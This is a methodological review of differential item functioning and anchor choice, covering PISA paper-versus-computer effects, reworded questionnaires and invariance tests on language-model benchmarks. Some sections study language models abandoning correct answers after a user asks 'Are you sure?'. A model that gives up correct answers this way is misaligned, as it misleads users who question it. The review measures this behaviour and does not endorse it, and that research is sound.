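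A model with ability 1 has a 0.73 chance of success on an item with difficulty 0 and a 0.50 chance on an item with difficulty 1. If a perturbation makes both items harder by 0.8 logits, their difficulties become 0.8 and 1.8, and the chances fall to 0.55 and 0.31. The chances would fall by the same amounts if the items stayed the same and the model's ability fell to 0.2.

Now let only the second item become harder, by 1.6 logits. The chances are 0.73 and 0.17. Many programs fix the scale by setting the average difficulty to zero in each condition, and on such a scale the results are:

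| | Original | Altered | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of item 1 | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 easier |
| Difficulty of item 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 harder |
| Ability | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 lower |

Both items appear to have changed, and the model appears to have become weaker. If the analyst uses item 1 as an anchor and fixes its difficulty at 0 in both conditions, only item 2 has changed, by 1.6, and ability is still 1. The two descriptions give identical probabilities. We know the anchored description is right only because we changed just item 2 when we built the example.

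The answers do determine how the two items moved relative to each other, because the gap between their difficulties grew from 1 to 2.6 logits on every scale. Some methods therefore test pairs of items instead of single ones. If the gap changes, at least one of the two items has shifted, but the test can't identify which. Both items could also have shifted equally, which would leave the gap unchanged.

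Average accuracy is even less informative. It falls from 62% to 43% if both items shift by 0.8, and to 45% if only the second shifts by 1.6.

### Choosing anchors

An item chosen as an anchor may itself have changed. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items. The first three are equally difficult for both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the analyst uses the fifth item as the anchor, it looks unchanged by construction. The three unchanged items then seem harder for the second group by 0.8, the fourth seems harder by 0.2, and the group's average ability seems 0.8 higher. The analyst can't detect this error from the model's fit.

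Real exams have the same problem. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-item exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first item as the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. Selecting the anchor by how unequally the differences are spread over the items led to the twelfth item instead.

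Several anchors are usually better than one. They make the link between the conditions more precise, and if one of them has changed, the model may fit badly enough to reveal it. But each additional anchor is another item that may have changed.

When analysts don't know which items are safe to use as anchors, they often use purification. They start with all items as provisional anchors, remove those that show DIF, and repeat the analysis until the set stops changing. Two examples with ten items show when this works. In both, the models' ability is constant, the average difficulty of the anchors fixes the scale, and the analyst removes any item whose difficulty seems to have shifted by more than 0.8 logits.

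If two of the ten items become harder by 1.6, the average shift is 0.32, so the two changed items seem 1.28 harder and the other eight seem 0.32 easier. The analyst removes the two, and the remaining eight give the right scale. If six items become harder by 1.6, the average shift is 0.96, so the six changed items seem only 0.64 harder and the four unchanged items seem 0.96 easier. The analyst therefore removes the four unchanged items and keeps the six changed ones. The procedure stops after this one removal, and the analyst concludes that ability fell by 1.6 and that the four removed items became easier.

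How well purification works also depends on the direction of the shifts. Zwick's 2012 review found that it improves detection when DIF runs mainly in one direction, can reduce detection when the shifts balance out, and is advisable when the pattern is unknown. In *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) also dispute the common assumption that purification always makes results more accurate. In a perturbation study, the shifts probably do run mainly in one direction, which favours purification as long as most items are unaffected.

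Another precaution is to check the anchors with a second method. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* picked its anchors with an item response test, then compared how different methods ranked the items by DIF. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.36 with logistic regression and 0.24 with Mantel-Haenszel. Even stronger agreement would not show whether a shift common to all items came from the items or from ability.

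### Methods that need no named anchors

Newer methods do not require the analyst to name anchors in advance, because they choose among the equivalent scales by making an assumption about the shifts as a whole. One approach picks the scale that minimises the sum of the absolute item shifts. Under the Rasch model, this is equivalent to setting the median shift to zero. Regularised methods penalise each non-zero shift while fitting the model, which shrinks small shifts to exactly zero. Bayesian methods for approximate invariance use a prior that lets every item shift a little but makes large shifts improbable.

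The table compares some of these choices for five items. True ability is constant throughout, so the correct estimate in every cell is zero.

| True increases in difficulty | Estimated fall in ability, mean shift set to zero | Median shift set to zero | Item 1 as anchor | Item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
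| 0.8 on every item | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The median works when more than half of the items are unchanged. It can also work if shifts in opposite directions happen to balance. When three of the five items shift together, the median treats their shift as a change in ability and makes the two unchanged items look easier. When all five shift, every method in the table gives the same wrong answer.

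These methods also differ in whether their p-values can be trusted. If an analyst uses the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other items, ordinary p-values ignore the uncertainty in that choice. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) points out that purification and regularised methods do not guarantee valid p-values or confidence intervals, and develops a method that can control the rate of false alarms. Wallin and Huang explain that this control relies on the smallest-total assumption, which the answers alone cannot confirm.

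### When the conversation touches every item

Adding "Are you sure?" after every answer alters every item. The software will still return a result, but it will usually treat the typical shift as a change in ability and flag only the items that shift differently.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* encounters this problem with translated benchmarks, where it describes matching on ability as ill-defined because the language itself affects how well models do overall. It uses the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks vary least between languages as anchors. But if translation made every item harder by the same amount, the ranks would stay the same, so a stable rank can't show that an item's difficulty is unchanged.

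We can say that a model's ability falls during a conversation even though its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. We would normally say that a tired student can do less arithmetic than usual, even though the student has forgotten nothing. One could instead define ability as fixed by the weights and count any drop in performance as an increase in difficulty. This is consistent, but it settles the question by definition. It also hides a practical difference between a conversation that makes a model worse at everything and one that affects only the disputed question.

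The conversation also helps determine the model's behaviour. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which studies psychological tests for language models, argues that the prompt is both the measuring instrument and part of the respondent, since it also sets the persona that takes the test. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a dissertation that treats prompt formats as groups in a DIF analysis, similarly holds that a prompt changes both the task's difficulty and the model's capability. Its statistical model separates a prompt's overall effect from the shifts of individual items. This helps find items that react unusually, but the overall effect could still combine changes in difficulty and capability.

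An anchor therefore has to come from the design of the study. The most promising candidate is probably a new, unrelated question asked later in the same conversation, whose answer isn't challenged. If models do worse on such questions than in a fresh conversation, the pushback has probably lowered their ability more generally. If they do equally well, the loss is specific to the challenged questions. This test assumes that the earlier exchange doesn't change what the new questions measure, which is plausible but uncertain, because a model that has just apologised may treat the next question as another trick.

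Very easy questions, such as 2 + 2, make poor anchors, even though their difficulty seems certain. A shift of 0.8 logits lowers a 99% success rate only to 97.8%, and a researcher would need well over a thousand answers in each condition to detect that drop reliably. Pushback may also change how difficult these questions are.

A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, can remove part of the problem. Comparing the challenged answers with the repeated ones keeps the number of turns and the scoring of the second reply the same, so any remaining drop comes from the challenge. However, the neutral turn is a control condition, not an anchor, so a uniform difference between the two conditions can still be interpreted in two ways.

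### DIF as a sign of a second trait

Anchors help locate a change, but they don't explain it. A common explanation for DIF is that the item draws on a trait the matching score leaves out. Michaelides goes further and treats this as part of what item bias means. On this view, an item with DIF measures something the matching score doesn't, since otherwise the score would have predicted the results.

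After pushback, the obvious candidate is the steadiness of the earlier example. Suppose two models both have an arithmetic ability of 1, and an item has difficulty 0. Each has a 0.73 chance of answering the original correctly. In the altered version the log-odds also depend on steadiness:

log-odds of a correct final answer = arithmetic + steadiness − difficulty

One model has a steadiness of 0, so pushback doesn't affect it, and its chance of answering correctly stays at 0.73. The other has a steadiness of −2, and its chance falls to 0.27. Their average is 0.50, the same as if the item had become one logit harder for both. An analyst who matches the models on arithmetic will flag the item as harder, although it's no harder for the steady model.

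The two explanations predict different results for individual models. If the item is just harder, models of equal arithmetic ability should lose about the same amount of accuracy. If steadiness matters, some models should consistently lose more than others of equal ability across the challenged items. A researcher can check this by estimating the condition's effect on each model within the mixed model. If steadiness does matter, matching the models on a separate measure of it, as well as on arithmetic, should also reduce the DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a similar pattern in a safety benchmark, where most DIF between developers disappeared once they matched models on narrower scores, though they do not rule out real differences between developers.

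If the researcher has no separate measure, a mixture model can sort the language models into hidden groups by their pattern of answers. It might find one group that yields to pushback and another that doesn't. Wallin and Huang caution that the fit does not identify what produced the groups, and that an unmodelled trait or a wrongly assumed distribution of ability can also create them. With a few dozen models, many of them closely related, such groups would be hard to trust without evidence from outside the test.

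Whether the second trait counts as bias depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a mathematics benchmark with formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that some models may handle better because of their training data. That advantage is a bias if the score is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but not if it is meant to show how well a model can help write mathematics papers, since that work requires LaTeX.

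The same holds for steadiness. If a developer claims that a model is good at arithmetic, a drop in its score after "Are you sure?" partly reflects something else, and the developer should remove the follow-up or report the challenged score separately. If the developer claims that users who question an answer will still end up with the right one, steadiness is part of what the test should measure, and removing the items with the most DIF would remove the evidence that matters most. The developer would then also need items on which the first answer is wrong and the user is right, so that a model can't score well just by never changing its answer.

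## Altered questions in human testing

In 2015 most countries in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares the skills of 15-year-olds, switched from paper tests to computer tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs PISA, kept many questions from earlier rounds to track trends. If those questions were harder on a screen, a country's score could fall even though its students had learned as much as before.

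### Paper and computer versions in PISA

The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes how the organisers tested this beforehand in a field trial covering 58 national centres. Within each school, they randomly assigned 23% of students to answer old questions on paper and 33% to answer the same questions on a computer. The rest answered new questions. Each of the 18 paper booklets had a matching computer version.

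Because the two groups were drawn at random from the same schools, their average ability was the same apart from chance. The analysts could therefore set ability equal in both groups and estimate a separate shift for each item without first choosing anchors. Items with a shift near zero could later serve as anchors. Comparisons of existing groups lack this advantage, and researchers who study translated tests can rarely avoid them, since they can't randomly assign French students to take a test in Finnish.

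The analysts compared three models of what the computer did to the log-odds of a correct answer:

- usual log-odds − one shift shared by all items
- usual log-odds − a separate shift for each item
- usual log-odds + item's own slope × a second trait, such as skill with computers

They judged the models partly by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each parameter. In science, AIC fell by about 16,700 from the first model to the second and by a further 4,750 from the second to the third. The third model fitted best in every subject, but the OECD chose the second because the extra gain was small by comparison and students' scores under the two models correlated at 0.999.

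That correlation is a good reason to report scores from the simpler model. It is weaker evidence that no second trait was involved, since a trait can noticeably affect a few items without changing many students' total scores. But in a sample this large, even a trivial second trait would improve the fit.

The OECD also inferred that the paper and on-screen versions measured the same constructs, because item difficulties on the two correlated at 0.94. But a high correlation, like the stable ranks of translated items, can't rule out a shift common to all items.

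The organisers treated 61 science items, 51 mathematics items and 65 reading items as fully comparable and used them to link the new scores to the old scale. For the other items, they kept the discrimination values but assigned new difficulty values. The number of items judged comparable depends on the criterion. *Investigating item parameter drift* examined 81 PISA mathematics items and found that only three had shifted between paper and computer by one criterion, and none by another.

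The analysts also compared the groups' backgrounds to check the random assignment. Gender and school grade each differed significantly in only one of 57 national or language samples, about what chance would produce, but reported internet use and reported smartphone use each differed in 20. Students answered these questions after two hours of testing, and the OECD suspects that working on a computer had influenced what they reported about their use of technology.

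### The dispute over the correction

FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison* (2018) presented trial results from Germany, Sweden and Ireland and called the effect of the computer version "HUGE". The two groups that answered the old questions included 3,438 students across the three countries. Students on computers scored lower than students on paper by 0.10 to 0.20 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.15 to 0.20 in reading, and 0.07 (Sweden) to 0.25 (Germany) in science. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is roughly 20 PISA points. The items' success rates on paper and on screen still correlated at about 0.95, so a high correlation can coexist with a large overall drop.

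The more serious finding is that students on computers still scored lower when the analysis used only the items that PISA treated as fully comparable. The gaps were about 0.1 standard deviations in reading and mathematics, and about 0.2 in science among German students. Most of these gaps were not statistically significant, but the German science gap was.

A gap like this can go unnoticed because a real shift may not be statistically significant. Suppose 3,000 students answer each version of an item, and half of those tested on paper get it right. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of 2 points would usually go undetected. If every anchor had such a drop, no single item would look suspicious, but an average student's estimated ability would fall by about 0.08 logits.

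When the OECD itself compared countries, only 6 of 171 differences between paper and computer were significant after the correction, and the average differences were between −0.02 and −0.03 logits. The averages are close to zero partly because the item shifts had already absorbed most of the overall effect. The spread is more informative. In mathematics, the national differences ranged from −0.36 to 0.28. The OECD warned that the national samples were too small to detect small or moderate effects, so its results don't really contradict those from the three countries.

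The move from paper to screen may also have changed what makes an item hard. PISA classifies its items by features such as the kind of thinking they require. In field-trial data from 13 countries, some of these features were related to difficulty differently on paper and on screen, even among the items treated as comparable. In its report on PISA 2022, the OECD maintained that most items were comparable and that separate parameters corrected for the rest.

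The trial could not show how strongly a student's ability on paper correlates with the same student's ability on a computer, because each student took only one version. In 2017, the organisers of TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, had students answer items in both formats, with half the students starting on paper and half on a computer. This design is closer to a perturbation study, in which the same language model answers both versions.

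PISA would have needed the same correction whether the computer made the questions harder or made the students temporarily worse at answering them, so the distinction hardly mattered. It does matter to a researcher studying what "Are you sure?" does to a language model. Random assignment shows that the altered version caused the drop, but not which of the two explanations is right, and a researcher can already show that much by giving both versions to the same model enough times.

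### Questions read aloud

Some alterations are meant to change the scores of certain test-takers. For example, schools may read a mathematics test aloud to students whose disability makes reading hard, to remove a demand unrelated to mathematics. On a reading comprehension test, the same help could remove part of what the test is meant to measure.

A rise in the scores of students with disabilities is not enough to show that a testing accommodation is fair. Suppose reading a question aloud raises their success rate from 40% to 55%. If other students go from 70% to 71%, the accommodation has probably removed an obstacle specific to the first group. If other students go from 70% to 82%, both groups gain about the same amount in log-odds, and the spoken version may simply be easier for everyone. To tell these cases apart, researchers need both groups to take both versions, ideally in a randomly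 assigned order.

### A depression questionnaire reworded by a language model

Researchers can now produce altered questions in large numbers, which makes checking them more work. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2024) wanted to make a daily depression questionnaire less repetitive, so they had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write 178 variants of its eight questions. A psychologist reviewed the variants for meaning and the researchers removed potentially dangerous ones, which left 67.

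They then randomly assigned 105 people to three groups of 35. For two weeks, an animated interviewer asked one group the standard questions, another the variants, and the third the variants with jokes and small talk added. The participants completed about 1,120 interviews in all.

Yun and colleagues compared the versions using alignment, which is related to the methods that need no named anchors. Alignment estimates each group's loadings (here called slopes) and intercepts separately, then chooses a factor mean and variance for each group so that the items differ as little as possible across groups. The chosen means and variances accounted for 99% of the variation in slopes between groups and 98% of the variation in intercepts. In every group, the questionnaire also correlated at 0.80 or more with another established measure of depression.

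The percentages are less reassuring than they look because alignment, like those methods, treats any effect shared by all the items as a difference in the underlying factor, depression. Random assignment makes a large real difference in depression between groups unlikely, but with 35 people per group, the difference between two group means still has a standard error of about 0.24 standard deviations from chance alone.

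Reliability fell from the standard questions to the variants. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items of a test go together, was 0.76 for the standard questions and 0.65 for the variants. For eight items with equal variances, this means the average correlation between two items fell from about 0.28 to 0.19. In the alignment analysis, a general weakening like this could be attributed to a smaller spread of depression in the group, or missed if it came from larger residuals, which the analysis did not compare.

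The wording may explain why the answers became less consistent. The standard item asks how often the person has felt depressed in the past seven days. One of its variants asks about changes in sleep patterns, which can have many causes besides depression. Other variants ask about the past day or give no period. All of these variants passed the psychologist's review, and most readers would agree that they concern depression, but they are not quite the same question as the standard item. The study gives good evidence that the reworded questionnaire as a whole still measures depression, but much weaker evidence that any one variant does.

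### Physics problems meant to be equally hard

When students in an exam receive different versions of a question, the versions should be about equally hard. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) generated banks of "isomorphic" problems, which require the same concepts and solution steps but differ in their stories and numbers. At least one physics lecturer reviewed each bank. The researchers used 20 banks in three exams in a course with more than 220 students, giving each student a randomly drawn problem from each bank.

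Liu and colleagues tested whether success rates differed within a bank more than chance would explain. In 15 of the 20 banks the differences were not significant, and they classified those banks as homogeneous.

But each variant had only about 5 to 20 answers. If 8 of 10 students solve one variant and 5 of 10 solve another, Fisher's exact test, the kind used here, gives a p-value of 0.35. The bank with the largest spread in success rates, a standard deviation of 0.262, passed the test, while another with a standard deviation of only 0.174 failed. The bank that passed had 48 variants and 242 students, or about five students per variant.

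The average spread across the banks was 0.154. With ten students per variant and an overall success rate of 71%, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.14. The true differences may therefore have been modest on average, but the data are too sparse to show that any particular pair of variants was equally hard.

In a problem from one of the failed banks, a 250 kg boat moving at 3 metres per second coasts 5 metres through water, with a drag of 150 newtons, and then stretches a net by 2 metres before it stops. The student must find the stiffness of the net. The boat is still in the water while the net stretches, so the drag acts over all 7 metres and the answer is 37.5 newtons per metre. A student who counts only the first 5 metres gets 187.5. The boat story adds a step that another setting might not need, and students did worse on this variant than on most others in the bank.

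Liu and colleagues found this explanation by reading a language model's wrong solution, not from the students' scores. They had 17 language models solve many of the problems as an inexpensive preliminary check. The student data indicated that three of the banks answered by both students and models were uneven, and the models' results flagged two of those three. The models also failed on two problems with unclear wording. Students had asked about the ambiguity in one of these problems during the exam, and the instructor had clarified it for the whole class, which may be why the student scores showed nothing unusual.

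### Why a flagged item is hard to explain

In the boat problem, the likely cause is visible once someone points it out. But reviewers of school tests often examine a flagged item and find nothing in it that would put one group at a disadvantage.

Some flags are false alarms. Calderón, Rodríguez and Cervantes compared two forms of a Colombian mathematics exam and ran simulations with very large and unequal groups. The rate of false alarms depended on the groups' sizes, the ratio between those sizes and the groups' difference in ability. Requiring a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance reduced false alarms with little loss of power. In the Colombian data, they found robust evidence that comparisons between scores were fair.

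Real DIF can be just as hard to explain. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics items for American students in grades 3 to 11. The models predicted DIF between eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or students with and without disabilities. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, with the highest share for gender.

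The 32% figure is better than it sounds because some of the variance was sampling error, which no text could predict. The gender DIF values had a standard deviation of 0.52 and an average standard error of 0.27, so sampling error made up roughly a quarter of their variance. Much of the real variation was still unexplained, perhaps partly because Maeda and Lu left out the reading and listening passages, an omission that affected 37% of the items.

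Many of the words that predicted DIF were ordinary school vocabulary, such as "summarize" and "equation". Maeda and Lu suggest that these words mark minor parts of the subject that the test is supposed to cover. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, writing items will show DIF in favour of girls, especially if the test has few of them. A reviewer will find nothing unfair in the wording of such an item, because it measures writing as intended. The DIF appears because the total score is too coarse to match students on writing ability.

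For other words, a plausible explanation may be wrong. In one item, the phrase "dog walks" predicted an advantage for students without disabilities, and Maeda and Lu suggest that some students with disabilities may have difficulty walking. That is possible, but the association is only a correlation, and deleting the phrase might change nothing.

A researcher who alters the text deliberately at least knows what changed. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), who call the causes of DIF a "notorious challenge", tried this approach on automated grading in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*. They inserted spelling errors or Spanish words into 5,875 student essays and had GPT-4o grade the content. Spelling errors had the largest effect, but they also altered more of the text. At the 20% level, they changed a fifth of all words, while Spanish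 nouns replaced only a fifth of the nouns.

GPT-4o also graded every unaltered essay twice. In the quarter of essays with the lowest first scores, the average score rose after the Spanish words were added, but this doesn't show that the words helped. The average rose even more when GPT-4o regraded the original essays, because many of them had landed in the lowest quarter through an unluckily low first score.

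## Invariance and item-functioning tests on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly to compare languages, to compare developers, or to compare models with people. Comparing languages is the closest precedent for a conversational perturbation, because the same models answer both versions of each question and the correct answer stays the same.

### The same questions in several languages

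Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the 250 school mathematics problems of the MGSM benchmark in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in seven languages. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination separately for each language, then compared the rankings across languages. All the models had open weights and fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

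They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all languages rank the items identically. On MGSM it was 0.544 for difficulty and 0.185 for discrimination. Unrelated rankings don't give a W of zero, however. Their average is 1 divided by the number of languages, or 0.09 here, so the value for discrimination is close to chance. A short formula converts W into the average rank correlation between two languages:

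average correlation = (number of languages × W − 1) / (number of languages − 1)

This gives 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Imprecise estimates explain only part of the low discrimination figure. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves of 51 and compared discriminations within one language, the average correlation was 0.61. The halves probably contained closely related models, which would inflate that figure somewhat, but it is still far above 0.10.

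They also checked whether similar languages had inflated the agreement on difficulty. When they removed the six Indo-European languages, W rose slightly, from 0.544 to 0.560, so they concluded that it had not been inflated. But with only five languages, the chance level of W is 0.20, and by the formula the average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.45. The fall is small, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the similar languages.

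They then tested individual items for DIF relative to English. On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items had shifted significantly in difficulty across the ten other languages, and the mean absolute shift was 1.14 logits. On Global MMLU, the share was 31.8% and the mean absolute shift was 1.50 logits. Swahili had the highest share on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

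Global MMLU had larger shifts but fewer significant ones. Many of its questions were easy for these models, which makes their difficulty, and any shift in it, hard to estimate. Noise also raises the mean absolute shift. With about 100 models, two equally difficult versions of a question would differ by about 0.2 logits on average by chance if half the models answered correctly, and by about 0.5 if 95% did. The observed means are well above these values, so much of the shift is probably real.

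### Anchors chosen for being stable

Dhar and colleagues chose the 63 MGSM items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. These anchors cannot reveal a shift common to all items, and the selection method has other weaknesses.

The 48.3% is a share of the 187 non-anchor items, which are by construction the less stable ones, and it amounts to about 90 items per language. If none of the anchors had changed, the share for the whole benchmark would be 36%.

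Selecting by rank probably also favours very easy and very hard items, because a small change in difficulty can move an item in the crowded middle past many others, while the hardest item in a set of 250 can't move any higher. The anchors may therefore include many items that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail, and such items link the scales imprecisely.

Some items will also have looked stable by chance, because the same answers were used to choose the anchors and to test the remaining items. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing the anchors with half the models and testing the remaining items with the other half, ideally keeping each model family within one half.

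Dhar and colleagues tested only shifts in difficulty. Discrimination varied most between languages, but they found no set of items with stable discriminations to use as anchors, so non-uniform DIF remains untested.

Analysts don't need anchors if they ask only how much a model's scores differ between two versions of an item. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) matches Chinese and English answers by model, run and item, and subtracts one score from the other. The study does not interpret these differences as DIF, because they include any general effect of language on a model's answers.

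### Two developers on a safety benchmark

HarmBench consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Stewart and colleagues tested whether 398 of its items measure a single tendency to refuse, using results from 81 models. When they matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on one overall score, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 13 items. When they matched the models on separate scores instead, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, only one flag remained. With logistic regression, the number fell from 17 to 2.

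A stricter threshold can't explain the fall. For each score, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and set the threshold from the largest result among the items. With fewer items, the largest chance result tends to be smaller, so the threshold for the narrower scores was probably lower.

The overall score seems to mix different traits. In a three-factor model, direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that success on the copyright items depends mostly on what a language model memorised in training, since it can't reproduce song lyrics it hasn't memorised.

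They warn, however, that narrower matching can hide real differences between developers. Suppose one developer trains its models to refuse copyright requests more firmly, which raises their log-odds of passing by 1 on all 100 copyright items. If the analyst matches models on the overall score, these items show DIF. If the analyst matches them on the copyright score instead, the DIF disappears, because the difference between developers, though just as large, now appears as higher copyright scores for that developer's models.

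A perturbation study should not use the challenged items to measure steadiness, because matching models on that measure could hide the effect under study.

The 13 flags are uncertain. The analysis sorted models into three ability bands, which leaves about four Anthropic models per band. The simulated models were also independent given their ability, whereas real models from one developer share training methods and data. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the DIF under the overall score. Scoring could also contribute to the DIF, because an item counted as passed only if two language-model judges both gave the response full marks. If the judges marked down the way one developer's models phrase certain refusals, the affected items would show DIF even though the models had refused.

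The same study illustrates the difference between DIF and impact. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no item showed DIF between the two groups under any of the scores. The closed models' advantage on each item was about what their higher overall ability would predict, as far as a test with so few models can detect.

### Chatbots and students

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people on a 22-question chemistry test, taken by 931 school students, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each exam 20 times, giving 120 "artificial students" per exam.

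Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each exam. In chemistry, the chatbots did better than students of equal overall ability on a question about conservation of mass, which the chatbots answered correctly in 98% of attempts and 48% of students answered correctly. They did worse on questions with diagrams of particles in solution. Two chemistry experts attributed the chatbots' weaknesses to visual interpretation, subtle wording and long calculations. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each question favoured and did not examine unflagged questions for the same features.

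The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged many more questions, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam. They included all 20 that logistic regression had flagged, but the two methods disagreed about which group each of those 20 favored. On one chemistry question, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot attempts were correct. The two groups had similar overall scores, yet Mantel-Haenszel indicated that the question favored the chatbots. The most likely explanation is that the group labels were reversed in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis.

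Zeinfeld and colleagues instead treated the disagreement as a sign of statistical noise. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times, counted each method's false alarms, and concluded that Mantel-Haenszel had a high rate. Their counts don't support this. On the entrance exam, Mantel-Haenszel raised 67 false alarms in 2,000 tests, or 3.4%, which is below its 5% significance level. Logistic regression raised none there, but on the chemistry test it raised at least 31, compared with 28 for Mantel-Haenszel.

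### Factor models that did not fit

Multi-group factor analysis has made less progress. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a personality questionnaire measures the same traits in language models as in people. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, which has 60 items on five traits such as extraversion. To obtain a sample from each model, they had it answer as 100 personas, for example a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily.

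The expected five-factor model fitted badly. The CFI was at most 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.58 for GPT-4, while Sühr and colleagues required at least 0.95. The CFI tends to understate the fit of a 60-item factor model in a sample of 100, but that is unlikely to account for values this low. Since no language model's answers passed this check, Sühr and colleagues did not go on to test metric invariance.

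Human answers don't fit the simplest factor models well either. When Sühr and colleagues gave each trait a single factor, the average CFI was 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4 in its better condition. With three subfactors per trait, the human value rose to 0.90. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brought it to an acceptable or nearly acceptable level, but the software could not find a solution for any of the language-model data with that factor included.

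A tendency to agree may be part of the problem. On another questionnaire, all three models often agreed both with statements such as "I am extraverted" and with their opposites. If some personas agree more than others, their scores on opposite statements will rise and fall together, even though the trait should move them in opposite directions.

Reliability alone would not have revealed the failure, because items can correlate strongly for reasons unrelated to the intended trait. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.90 for GPT-4, higher than the human value of 0.87.

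The human traits don't reappear when the sample consists of different models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores, even though the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy and the need for certainty. This component partly reflected how readily a model agrees with statements about having feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are.

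These failures concern questionnaires without correct answers, and factor models may work better for benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors reproduced the correlations between the benchmarks well, with a CFI of 0.97. This is a weaker test than the CFI suggests, because the factor model uses 21 free parameters to reproduce only 28 correlations. Still, it suggests that a researcher could apply multi-group factor analysis to a perturbed benchmark by scoring a hundred or more models on clusters of items.

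### Few models, and many of them related

The number of models limits what any of these methods can detect. The table extends the earlier calculation for 40 models to other sample sizes, again assuming independent answers to the two versions. It also assumes the most favourable case, in which all models have the same ability and half of them answer the original item correctly.

| Models per version | Smallest significant shift (logits) | Success rate falls from 50% to |
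|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.85 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.78 | 31% |
| 102 | 0.55 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 46% |

StabilityBench, one of the conversational experiments described later, tests nine models. Giving both versions of each item to the same models improves precision, but testing hundreds of items at once requires a stricter significance threshold, which makes differences harder to detect.

Many models are also variants of one another. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that they came down to 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of model family and size. If relatives tend to succeed and fail on the same items for reasons other than ability, each additional one contributes less information. For groups of equal size, the approximate number of independent models is

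effective number = number of models / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation between relatives)

If 1,000 models fall into 50 groups of 20 related models, the effective sample size is about 208 when the correlation within groups is 0.2 and about 95 when it is 0.5. A paired design cancels out whatever related models have in common on both versions of an item, but not a shared way of reacting to the perturbation.

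Paquin and Jain regard this redundancy as harmless for item difficulties, and show that estimates from two random halves of the models correlate at 0.99. But both halves contain models from the same families, so the correlation doesn't show whether the same items would be hard for a new family. Dependence among questions made a large difference in their own analysis of whether features of a question's text predict its difficulty in the same way in scientific subjects as in others. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ when they treated the 14,042 questions as independent, but 0.06 in the strictest test that allowed for the questions coming from only 57 subjects.

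Related models do not always score alike, however. On the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found, scores ranged from −10.3 to 8.1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, so grouping models by developer alone would exaggerate their similarity on that measure. Researchers have to estimate the correlation between related models from the data for each kind of item.

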